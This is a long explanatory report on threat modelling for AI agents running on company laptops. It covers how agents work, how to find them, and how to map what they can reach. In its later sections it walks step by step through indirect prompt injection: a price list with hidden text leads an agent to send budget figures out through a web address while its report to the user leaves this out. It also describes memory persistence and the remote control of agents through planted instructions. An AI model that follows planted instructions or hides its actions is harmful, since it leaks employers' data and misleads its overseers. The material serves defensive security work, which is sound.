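# Threat models for autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints

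## What endpoint agents are and what a threat model does

An endpoint agent is software on an employee's computer in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps. The endpoint is the computer, which may be a laptop, a desktop or a virtual desktop. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into commands, so a request in plain English can end in an edited file, a running program or an email to a customer. Security teams already use the word "agent" for the monitoring programs they install on endpoints. Those programs follow rules a vendor wrote in advance, whereas an endpoint agent chooses each step as it goes, usually with the access of the employee who started it.

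A threat model is a structured account of how a system could cause harm and what its owner will do about it. For endpoint agents, it has to start with the agent loop, because much of what can go wrong follows from it.

### The agent loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a one-line definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) A tool is a function that the model can call, such as running a shell command, reading a file or sending a message. Their example is a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. With a few details filled in, it goes like this:

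1. The request arrives from a chat window, a messaging app or a timer. The agent runtime, which is the program around the model, picks it up. If the agent listens to outside channels, a gateway first checks whether the sender may talk to it at all.
2. The runtime assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (here a weather service and a spreadsheet writer), relevant memory such as the user's home city, any earlier conversation, and the request.
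3. The runtime sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a structured request for a tool call. Here it requests the forecast tool, with the city and the dates as arguments.
4. The runtime executes the call. The model has no connection to the weather service; the runtime does the contacting.
5. The runtime adds the forecast to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model, which now requests a call that writes seven rows to a file.
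6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model produces a message without a tool call, or until the runtime reaches its limit on steps. The user then reads that the spreadsheet is ready.

Commercial products work the same way. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle for Claude Code, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an engineer's account of it for OpenAI's Codex.

Most of the security trouble starts at step 5, when the result of a tool call is added to the prompt as more text. Bolin explains that in Codex each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a web page the agent read in the first minute is still in the prompt half an hour later, alongside the employee's instructions. Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of priority), but a role only indicates how much weight the model should give a passage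 and doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in it. An attacker who can write to anything the agent reads can try to plant instructions there, a technique researchers call indirect prompt injection.

The loop also makes the final message a poor record of what happened. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, and that its main output is often the changes it makes on the machine. Pirch and colleagues add that the intermediate messages can hold sensitive data that never appears in the visible reply.

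### The parts of an agent

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, the runtime is like the kernel that decides what the user may do, and tools are like the system calls through which every request must pass. The comparison is most useful where the two differ: a real kernel runs beneath the user's programs and enforces its rules whatever the user tries. In many of the agents the researchers examined, the model's interface, the tools, the memory and the file access share one trust domain, and some security rules exist only as text in the prompt.

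Skills are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that give an agent a new ability. A skill is closer to advice than to a fixed procedure. The model reads the instructions and then chooses the tool calls itself, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different runs, and the agent may not do what a reviewer would expect from reading the instructions. Skills that bundle scripts also bring third-party code onto the endpoint, and a malicious skill is an obvious way for an attacker to gain access.

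An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. According to Bolin's account, the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a session, so the tools it offers may no longer match the ones a team approved.

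Memory is what the agent keeps between tasks, commonly in ordinary text files. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the runtime periodically replaces a long conversation with a compacted version. Pirch and colleagues consider this step sensitive because an error or a planted instruction can carry over into the summary and affect later work. In Codex, the compacted version includes an encrypted item, so an investigator with a copy probably could not read everything the model was working from.

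The scheduler starts the loop at set times with nobody at the keyboard. Stored credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that let the agent use the model and the employee's accounts. Together with the user account's permissions, they largely determine the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or contact. Reach depends on the installation, so a more careful model may misuse it less often but does not reduce it.

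### Kinds of endpoint agent

Coding agents are the most established kind. Anthropic's Claude Code runs in a terminal. OpenAI released Codex as a command-line program in April 2025, and by mid-March 2026 Codex had more than two million weekly users across its versions. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a typical job, adding a "like" button, in which Claude Code reads the existing source, changes it and runs the tests before returning the work. These products can do more than code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program can help with anything a person can do from the command line, including searching files and researching topics, so a threat model should treat it as a general operator of the computer.

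Desktop file and office agents apply the same loop to documents. Anthropic introduced one such agent, Claude Cowork, in January 2026. The user gives it access to a folder, and it sorts, reads and rewrites the files or drafts new ones. Its users may have little experience judging technical requests before approving them.

Browser agents click, type and read inside web pages. They need few permissions on the computer because the employee's logged-in sessions already give them access to email, customer records and the payroll system. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, can work this way. The distinction between browser agents and the other kinds is fading. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT app and Codex in one desktop program. In July it merged the Codex and ChatGPT apps, so someone who installed a chatbot last year may now have a coding agent.

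Always-on assistants wait for messages and timers around the clock. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It was called CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January 2026. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, then OpenClaw three days later because he disliked the sound of Moltbot. Early installations may still carry the older names. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict its use at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. Pirch and colleagues report that it had more than 360,000 GitHub stars by May, which measure interest rather than installations. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August with easier setup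 and shared sessions, but the sandbox is still off by default.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal, Telegram and Discord. On first use, in a step known as hatching, it asks its owner questions and stores the answers in text files that also describe how the agent should behave. Security guidance in those files is advice to the model, and later text can override it. The agent can extend itself by installing skills from marketplaces that offer more than a million of them or by changing its own code.

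For these reasons, Pirch and colleagues consider OpenClaw and its relatives the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface among publicly available agents. They exclude coding agents from their study on the grounds that these are more tightly controlled. That contrast is fair when the vendor hosts the whole environment, but weaker for a coding agent on a laptop with several MCP servers attached. A company policy that names only OpenClaw also does not cover its relatives, which include IronClaw, designed primarily for security; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a sandbox.

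### What "local" usually means

Vendors describe many of these products as local, which can mislead. The word usually means that the actions happen on the endpoint, while the model may run in a data centre elsewhere. For example, the Codex command-line runtime is on the employee's laptop, but it sends a request over the internet each time it needs the model's next step. That request contains the conversation so far, including the file contents and command output that the agent has collected. The replies contain tool calls, which the runtime executes on the laptop.

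Where an agent's data goes and where its commands take effect are separate questions. OpenAI offers some customers Zero Data Retention, which limits what OpenAI stores, but the text still leaves the organisation. An organisation can also point Codex at any server that supports the same interface, including one of its own. Using its own server keeps the prompts in-house but doesn't limit what the agent can delete or whom its tools can contact. Codex Cloud is easily confused with the Codex program on the laptop, but it carries out its tasks in a remote environment.

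### What a threat model does

Adam Shostack, a security engineer, popularised a way of threat modelling that rests on four questions. Here they are for the spreadsheet task, on a laptop where the agent can also use the employee's email account:

- **What are we working on?** An agent that can call a weather service, write anywhere in the employee's documents and send mail in the employee's name. The email access has nothing to do with the forecast, but it belongs in the answer.
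- **What can go wrong?** The weather service's reply could contain hostile instructions that lead the agent to mail out a file. Or the agent could simply overwrite the department's budget, with no attacker anywhere.
- **What will we do about it?** The team could confine writing to one folder and remove the email credential.
- **Did we do a good enough job?** Someone tries to make the agent write outside the folder and confirms that the attempt fails, then asks again when the employee adds a skill.

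An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would hurt the organisation, such as the budget file, the email credential or the ability to speak in the employee's name. An adversary is a person or group who would cause that harm on purpose. A useful description of an adversary covers what they know and what they can access, because knowing their motive alone doesn't help much in working out which controls would stop them.

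A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees, which makes it a place to put a check. Pirch and colleagues draw three in their architecture: one where outside content reaches the agent, one between the resources the model can use directly and the runtime's core, and one between the runtime and the host's file system. The forecast crosses the first boundary on its way in, and the finished spreadsheet crosses the last on its way to disk.

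Likelihood is how probable a harm is over a stated period, given the controls in place. Impact is how much damage it would do. They need separate ratings because an agent that often misplaces a file calls for a different response from one that might once leak an administrator's password.

A threat model also has to state its assumptions, and Pirch and colleagues give a good example. Their attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine, and can reach the agent only through its message channels or the skills, files and websites it uses. They treat the model as completely untrusted because language models seem unlikely to become reliably resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future. They don't dismiss defences inside the model, but they want the runtime's rules to hold even when those defences fail. That seems the right starting point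 for a company too, because a model that resists most planted instructions makes a successful attack less likely, but the impact of one still depends on what the agent can reach.

Their exclusions suit a security team less well. They leave out attacks on the agent's web management page, which they consider a matter for ordinary web security, and they assume that the initial pairing between user and agent is secure. Those limits are sensible for a research paper, but a security team is responsible for the management page too, and it has to plan for the overwritten budget, which would never appear in an attacker-based model.

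### The NIST frameworks and the change from "AI" to "SI"

Two frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help an organisation fit a threat model into its wider risk management. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 gives organisations of every size and sector guidelines and a common language for managing cybersecurity risks, according to a draft NIST guide quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) helps organisations manage the risks of the AI systems they design, develop, deploy or use, and make those systems more trustworthy.

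Readers of federal guidance will now see both "Artificial Intelligence" (AI) and "Super Intelligence" (SI) used for the same technology. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace the older term and its abbreviation with the new ones in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now, SI has the existing legal definition of AI, but the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new one. The federal term therefore covers an assistant that fills in spreadsheets, whereas researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a machine far beyond human ability.

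Agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or other historical documents, so the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its title while newer publications use the new term, "Super Intelligence" (SI). The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that NIST and two other agencies issued incident guidance on 16 October with that term in its title. The guidance builds on CSF 2.0. Later writers sometimes change old titles too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* calls the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 the "2025 SI Action Plan", so finding a federal document may require searching under both names.

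## Finding the agents and mapping what they can reach

Answering Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", requires a list of agents, and few security teams have a complete one. The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers, and 63% said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). An agent can appear as a desktop app, an editor extension, a script in someone's home folder or a permission in a cloud account. No single search covers all of these, so a team has to search several places and merge the results by device and user.

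### Where to look on the endpoint

The easiest place to start is the software inventory that most companies already keep. It lists desktop apps such as Claude Desktop and Cursor with their versions, but it often omits programs employees install in their home folders. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, OpenClaw needs no administrator rights to install, so it may never pass through the company's installer. A search for OpenClaw should also include its earlier names.

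Defenders can find active agents by listing running processes. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026), which introduced Microsoft's discovery feature, describes local agents as ordinary processes. An agent written in TypeScript or Python may appear only under its interpreter's name, so the search has to cover full command lines. Listening ports, where programs wait for connections, can reveal an always-on assistant's gateway or a local model server such as Ollama.

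A single scan misses any agent that isn't running at that moment, and coding agents start and stop all day. At companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers launch the tool an average of 6.45 times per machine per day, according to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026). Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software is a better source because it records activity over time. The free tool described in Help Net Security's *OpenClaw Scanner* searches existing EDR records for signs of OpenClaw and installs nothing on the laptops.

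A list of installed software may show a code editor or browser but not the agents running inside it. Microsoft's discovery feature supports six VS Code extensions, including Cline and Roo Code, but no browser extensions. A team has to find browser extensions through its browser management console, where it should also check for agent features built into the browser.

Configuration folders give the most detail. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues the folders that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity command-line program leave in an employee's home directory. The settings in these folders show which projects the employee has marked as trusted, whether the agent asks before sensitive actions, how its sandbox works and which MCP servers it can use. However, a folder can remain after the program is removed, and an option typed at launch can override the saved settings.

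The same folders may contain login tokens and full transcripts, so the scan needs limits. *AI Discovery*, the documentation for Cisco's DefenseClaw scanner, describes sensible limits. The scanner records the names of environment variables but never their values, and it replaces file paths with hashes. Checks of shell history and network lookups can be turned on or off separately, and Cisco advises clearing the broader scans with the company's privacy team first.

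MCP settings list the servers an agent can start or connect to, often with the keys it uses. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* reports that the company found 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, but the count leaves little doubt that people store keys in these files. The settings don't show what a server's tools can do, so someone has to look that up for each server.

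Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook. A job that starts an agent appears in the operating system's scheduler, but an assistant that runs all day can keep its schedule in its own files. Cisco's documentation lists fifteen kinds of evidence that its scanner collects, and scheduled jobs are not among them.

Traffic to model providers is weak evidence of an agent, because ordinary chatbots produce it too. Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding AI use, detected OpenAI in 96.9% of the organisations it monitors and Anthropic in 94.5%, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Help Net Security, 2026). An agent whose model runs on the laptop produces no such traffic, which is the main warning from Josh McCarthy, an executive at the security vendor Arms Cyber, in *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026). Its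 other connections, such as those for browsing or sending email, still cross the network.

Providers' records show companies part of what agents do. Anthropic's Compliance API gives a company its Claude Code transcripts, but The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) notes that the API misses local settings, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), and activity with other providers' models.

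Products that combine several of these searches also have gaps. Microsoft's feature is still in preview and works only on devices that are enrolled in Defender for Endpoint and run Microsoft's antivirus in active mode. The documentation covers Windows, but Shteinberg's June announcement also included macOS, so a company with Macs should check for macOS support before relying on the feature. It detects only agents on its supported list, so an empty result doesn't prove that a laptop has no agents.

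### Agents that reach company data from elsewhere

Some agents use company data without running on a company laptop. Many connect through OAuth grants, the permissions an employee gives by clicking "allow" when a tool asks to read email or files. Nudge Security found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organisations and an OpenAI integration in 67%. The data travels directly between cloud services, outside the company's network monitoring, and a grant lasts until someone revokes it. Administrators can list the grants in the company's identity provider and in services such as Google Workspace.

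Employees also build agents inside project trackers, customer databases and automation services. Help Net Security reports a median of seven such agents among organisations that have at least one. Endpoint tools miss these agents, so someone has to check each platform's admin console. An agent that uses an employee's OAuth grant or API key may also have no separate identity to search for, since the logs show only the employee.

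Personal assistants are even harder to find. Anthropic's Claude Duet (launched on 21 October 2026), OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark run largely in the provider's cloud and connect to a person's accounts. *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) warns that a separate work laptop doesn't keep work data separate, because an employee can give one assistant access to both personal and work accounts.

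A list of OAuth grants will show an assistant that connects to the work account in the official way, but not one that logs in with a password. Muse can do this if the employee shares the password, and the login may look like the employee using an unfamiliar device. The company will probably have to ask its staff, who are more likely to answer honestly if there is no penalty for a first disclosure.

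### How many employees run agents

Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software, has the best measurement of AI coding assistant use on endpoints, based on activity across its own customers. In June 2026, 55.5% of developers at those companies used the assistants, up from 49.5% in December 2025 but down from 60.5% in May. The share running autonomous agents could be lower, because the category includes GitHub Copilot, which some developers may use only for suggestions.

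A survey by JetBrains (2026), which sells coding tools, found much higher use. Between May and July, 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. The survey included agents that run in the cloud and relied on self-reports, which probably explains part of the difference. Cyberhaven's figure is the better guide to how many laptops run agents.

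Much less is known about other employees. Cyberhaven found that the combined number of people using the Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot desktop apps rose 43.2% between January and June. Claude Desktop's users increased 1,233% from a small base, while the other two apps lost users. These growth rates don't show what share of all employees have an agent on their laptop.

Figures for unapproved use are weaker. A Fortune 500 company turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery in August and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints, of which it had approved 300. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that CrowdStrike's president presented these numbers while launching a product, and that the company would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning tools employees adopt without their employer's oversight.

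Agent totals also depend on the counting rule. Microsoft counts one agent for each combination of user, device and agent type, so a developer with three products on each of two laptops has six agents. Under a rule like that, 18,000 agents could belong to far fewer employees. Reco (2026), another vendor, reports that 80% of AI tools operate without IT oversight, but a tool with one user counts as much toward that figure as a tool with thousands.

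A company planning its first scan can reasonably expect to find agents on about half of its developers' machines. It has little basis for estimating the number on other machines until it scans them.

### What an agent changes on a laptop

An ordinary laptop already holds valuable files, saved passwords and logged-in sessions, and malware can use all of them. But the text on it is mostly harmless. An emailed request to send the customer list to a stranger has no effect unless the employee acts on it.

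An agent on an employee's laptop usually has no more access than the employee, but it can act on text that no person has read first. It also adds a regular flow of data to a model provider, a folder of tokens and transcripts that an attacker would want, and any skills and MCP servers the employee has installed. How much this matters depends on which functions the agent has.

An agent that executes code takes in source files, error messages, package documentation and the output of earlier commands, much of it written by strangers. It runs commands under the employee's account, so it can use every command-line program and any cloud key those programs can access. It could delete a database or introduce a flaw into code that later goes to customers. If it lacks a suitable tool, it can write a new program, so a short list of tools does little to limit an agent that has a shell.

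Browsing exposes the agent to the widest range of inputs, since anyone can publish a web page or comment on one. A mistake or a planted instruction could lead the agent to use the employee's logged-in sessions to change a customer record, approve a payment or post confidential text in a public form. Even opening a web address can send data out, because the address itself can contain the data.

A file-management agent works in places such as downloads folders and shared drives, which are full of documents from outside the company. It needs permission to read and change whole folders, often including files unrelated to its task. It may expose a document by copying it into a prompt, or overwrite the only good version. If the folder synchronises with a shared drive, the damage spreads to colleagues' copies.

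Scheduled tasks also take in whatever has arrived since the last run, such as overnight email, and anything the agent stored in memory. They need credentials that work while the employee is away, and usually permission to act without asking. A bad instruction or a simple error can therefore repeat on every run until someone notices.

An agent becomes more dangerous when it combines the four properties named in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026): it takes in untrusted content, continues tasks by itself, accepts extensions, and has access to files, credentials and system functions. The paper describes these properties as "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing". It supports this with a design argument rather than an experiment.

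If an agent can only browse, a hostile page might misuse the employee's web accounts, but it can't reach the files on the laptop. If the agent can also access files, the page could get it to send private data out. That completes what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", which TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* lists as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Code execution lets the agent search the whole disk for keys and use them on other systems. If the agent runs on a schedule, all this can happen overnight, when nobody is there to stop it.

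Some of these combinations come in a single MCP server. Reco analysed 500 published MCP servers and found that 62% could both read local files and connect to the internet, and half could run shell commands. Many of the servers need these capabilities for legitimate work, but an employee who installs one "file helper" may also be giving the agent a way to send files over the internet.

### Drawing the data-flow diagram

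A data-flow diagram shows where information enters a system, what handles it and where it can leave. This one shows the forecast agent from earlier, which now runs every Monday at 07:00 with access to the employee's documents and email. Boxes are programs, data stores or services; arrows are data or commands; and lettered broken lines are trust boundaries.

```
        Employee, chat channel or timer
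              |
              | request
- - - - - - - | - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - A
              v
+----------------------------+         B      +------------------+
| AGENT RUNTIME              | prompt  :      | MODEL            |
| memory, skills,            |---------:----->| in the provider's|
| settings, schedule         |<--------:------| data centre      |
|                            |  call   :      |                  |
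+----------------------------+         :      +------------------+
        |           ^
        | call      | result
- - - - | - - - - - | - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - C
        v           |
+----------------------------------------------+
| TOOLS                                        |<---- CREDENTIALS
| shell, file access, browser, MCP servers     |
+----------------------------------------------+
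    |         ^             |         ^
    | write   | read        | send    | content
- - | - - - - | - - D     - | - - - - | - - - - - - - - - - - - E
    v         |             v         |
+------------------+   +--------------------------------------+
| LAPTOP           |   | OUTSIDE SERVICES                     |
| files, programs  |   | websites, email, company cloud apps  |
+------------------+   +--------------------------------------+
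```

The map starts with the runtime and shows everything that can trigger it. At boundary A, a control should check who is making the request. At boundary B, the prompt leaves the company and an untrusted tool call comes back. Pirch and colleagues did not include B among their three boundaries, but a company needs it because the model provider is a separate organisation. If the model runs on the laptop, its box moves but boundary B stays, because the model's output is no more trustworthy there.

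The runtime should decide at C whether to allow each call. D separates the tools from the rest of the laptop, and a sandbox would enforce it. E separates the tools from outside services, and it is where data can leave and hostile text can enter. A remote MCP server belongs in its own box on the far side of E.

The map should also include flows that a drawing of a single task leaves out. Li and colleagues divide an agent's operation into eight stages, three of which are easy to forget: loading skills and plugins, delivering the reply, and storing logs. A skill comes from a marketplace and loads directly into the runtime. A reply may go to a group chat that includes outsiders. Text from a web page can be saved in memory or a log and return in a later prompt, so the map should have arrows both to and from those stores.

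Credentials take the most work to map, because each one gives access to further systems. Shteinberg gives the example of a ChatGPT Desktop agent on a machine tied to one Amazon Web Services account. The agent has no cloud permissions of its own, but through that account it can reach stored data, an encryption key, several servers and another AI agent, all of which belong on the diagram.

Microsoft offers ready-made queries that trace such paths, but the query that links agents to people includes every user with credentials on the device, even those who don't run the agent. The query for sensitive assets follows exactly two links beyond the device, so it omits anything three links away. A key that an employee pasted into a settings file may not appear at all, in which case the team has to add it by hand.

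With the finished diagram, the team picks an arrow that brings in outside text and follows it to every arrow that can change something or send data out. For the forecast agent, one path runs from the weather service through the runtime and the model to the email account. If no check along that path would stop a confidential attachment from being sent, the team has found a threat to rate.

### The inventory record

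Each agent then needs a record that someone can keep up to date. The right-hand column shows a possible record for the forecast agent.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person responsible, the device, the user account, and whether the agent login is a company or personal one | Finance analyst; work laptop; company login |
| Version | Product and version, with dates first and last seen | Current release; last seen Monday |
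| Model provider | Who supplies the model and where it runs | Outside provider; provider's data centre |
| Tools | Built-in tools, skills and MCP servers | Weather service, file writer, email |
| Credentials | What each one opens and when it expires, never the secret itself | Email token for the analyst's full mailbox; no expiry |
| Data classes | The most sensitive data within reach, not just what the task uses | Confidential: budgets in the same folder |
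| Schedule | What starts the agent, and when | Mondays at 07:00 |
| Approval mode | Which actions run without asking | All of them, as nobody is present |

The login type is included because an employee may use an approved product with a personal account, which is not covered by the company's contract with the provider. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes a filter for finding such accounts.

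Automatic discovery can fill in only part of the record. Microsoft's inventory supplies the agent's name, version, device, user, dates, configured MCP servers and whether it approves its own actions. The owner will usually have to supply the data classes and schedules. Because Microsoft shows Claude Code as one entry even when it runs in fifteen project folders, the record should also note any project with looser settings than the rest.

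Cisco's scanner marks each finding as new, changed or gone, so the team can use its results to decide when to update the diagram. A new version number may need only a quick edit, but a new credential or MCP server changes the agent's reach, so the team should redraw the diagram before approving the change.

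## Hostile instructions in the content an agent reads

The path from the weather service to the email account is dangerous only if text in a forecast can change what the agent does. Indirect prompt injection makes that possible, and the attacker may not know who the employee is.

### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Older software has a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website includes it in its own database query. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent fix.

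An agent's runtime puts trusted instructions and outside text into one prompt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 publication from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), identifies this lack of separation as the weakness that attackers exploit. Role labels don't fix this, because training only makes a model tend to favour some roles over others, and an attacker's wording can overcome that tendency.

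The same planted text may fail against an agent on one run and succeed on another, so one failed attack in testing doesn't show that the agent is safe. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this variation with SQL injection, which produces the same outcome every time.

Users also want agents to follow some of the instructions they find. An employee may ask a coding agent to install a program by following its setup guide, or to fix a bug in the way a customer's ticket describes. A rule against following any instructions in documents would prevent that work. The model has to distinguish instructions that serve the employee's request from those that don't, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

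Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its training or its standing instructions forbid. An attack may need both, but Brodt and colleagues point out that injection alone can be enough when the attacker wants an action the model would perform anyway. Many actions on an endpoint are of this kind, such as forwarding an attachment or deleting an old file, so a model that always refuses to write malware may still forward the wrong attachment.

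### From a received document to a data leak

Suppose an agent can read a finance analyst's documents and open web pages. An attack on it could go like this:

1. The attacker, posing as a supplier, emails the analyst a price list with a few extra lines in tiny, pale type. The lines describe a routine-sounding requirement, such as checking the prices against the customer's current budget on the supplier's website.
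2. The analyst saves the file and asks the agent to compare the new prices with last year's. The file-reading tool extracts the text without its size or colour, so the hidden lines now look like all the others.
3. The runtime adds the text to the prompt, which now contains the analyst's request and the attacker's.
4. The model treats the check as part of the job and requests a call that opens the budget. The runtime executes it because the analyst's account can read that file.
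5. The model requests a page on the attacker's website, with budget figures in the web address. The browser tool opens the page, and the attacker's server records the address.
6. The agent finishes the comparison and presents an accurate table of prices. Its final message mentions neither the budget nor the website.

The agent might make any of these calls in normal work, so a control that flags only unusual tools would miss the attack. The analyst also has little reason to check, because the work they asked for is correct.

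Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) describes a very similar sequence that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in Google's Antigravity coding program. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as an integration guide. The model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by having a browser subagent (a second agent started for one job) visit a malicious site.

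Besides tiny type, Brodt and colleagues list other ways to hide instructions: in Unicode characters that a model reads but many programs don't display, and inside images and audio. An employee who looks through a document before giving it to an agent may therefore see nothing wrong.

### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

The price-list attack met all three of Willison's conditions: the agent had access to private data (the budget), read untrusted content (the hidden lines) and could send data out (through the web connection). Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the theft.

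In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) defines the third condition, a way to send data out, to include any tool that can make a web request or load an image, and even a link that the agent displays for the user to click. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Nobody blocks these routes for an employee who combines tools from several vendors. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish data from it in a pull request (a proposed code change).

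The conditions describe theft, so they miss other kinds of harm. An agent that reads outside files and can delete things can destroy a folder without access to private data or an outgoing connection. It could also do damage by changing something small. In one test scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a marketing email instructs an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline even though no data leaves the mailbox.

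Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's main example is an email assistant. It could satisfy the rule by reading only mail from trusted senders, having no access to sensitive data, or sending nothing to new recipients until a person has checked the draft.

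Because C includes changing state, the rule can cover deletion, but only if the team interprets B broadly. Suppose an agent tidies a shared folder that holds published brochures and files uploaded by customers. The agent has A and C, and someone who takes B to mean confidential data would approve it. An instruction planted in an upload could then make the agent empty the folder. The team should therefore treat anything whose loss would cause harm as sensitive, even if it is public.

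An agent without C, the ability to change state or communicate externally, can still cause harm through its answer. Hidden text in an invoice could lead it to report that a new bank account matches the company's records, and the analyst would then make the payment. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's response, which it considers a lower-consequence outcome, but that seems to understate the risk to a finance department.

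Keeping untrusted content away from an agent depends on knowing which content to trust. A known sender is weak evidence that content is safe, because an attacker may control a colleague's account, or a colleague may unknowingly forward a hostile document. Meta's example of an internal coding agent, which accepts only data from approved authors, has the same problem because an approved author can paste in text from anywhere.

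The forecast agent shows how strict the rule becomes on an endpoint. It reads a weather service's reply (A), has access to the employee's documents (B) and can send email (C). Removing the email credential doesn't remove C, because writing a spreadsheet also changes state. The agent could satisfy the rule by working in a folder with no sensitive data or by waiting for approval, but nobody is there to approve anything at 07:00. Meta acknowledges that background processes are hard to fit into the rule, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

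The rule also counts properties within a single session, but an agent with memory can carry text from one session to the next. It could read a hostile page on Monday, when it has no access to anything sensitive, and save part of it as a note. On Tuesday, it could load the note in a session with access to the payroll system. Unless the team treats memory as an untrustworthy input under the rule, both sessions appear to comply with it.

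### How one injection lasts and spreads

Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for malicious prompts that behave like malware. They divide an attack into seven stages, although attackers can skip or combine them:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the prompt |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals, if necessary |
| Reconnaissance | The model follows instructions to find out which files and tools it has |
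| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond the current session |
| Command and control | The agent regularly fetches new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The instructions reach other agents, applications or people |
| Actions on objective | The agent steals, deletes, pays or runs code |

Persistence takes two main forms. In the weaker form, the text stays in a mailbox, calendar or shared drive and takes effect whenever a search brings it back into a prompt. In the stronger form, the text is saved in the agent's own memory, which the runtime loads regardless of what the employee asks about. A clean-up has to cover both the original email and the saved memory, because deleting one doesn't remove the other.

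SpAIware, Johann Rehberger's September 2024 attack on ChatGPT, planted instructions in its memory to keep sending data out in later sessions. In an October follow-up, the planted instructions made ChatGPT keep checking a set of GitHub issues for new commands, so the attacker could control it remotely by editing those issues.

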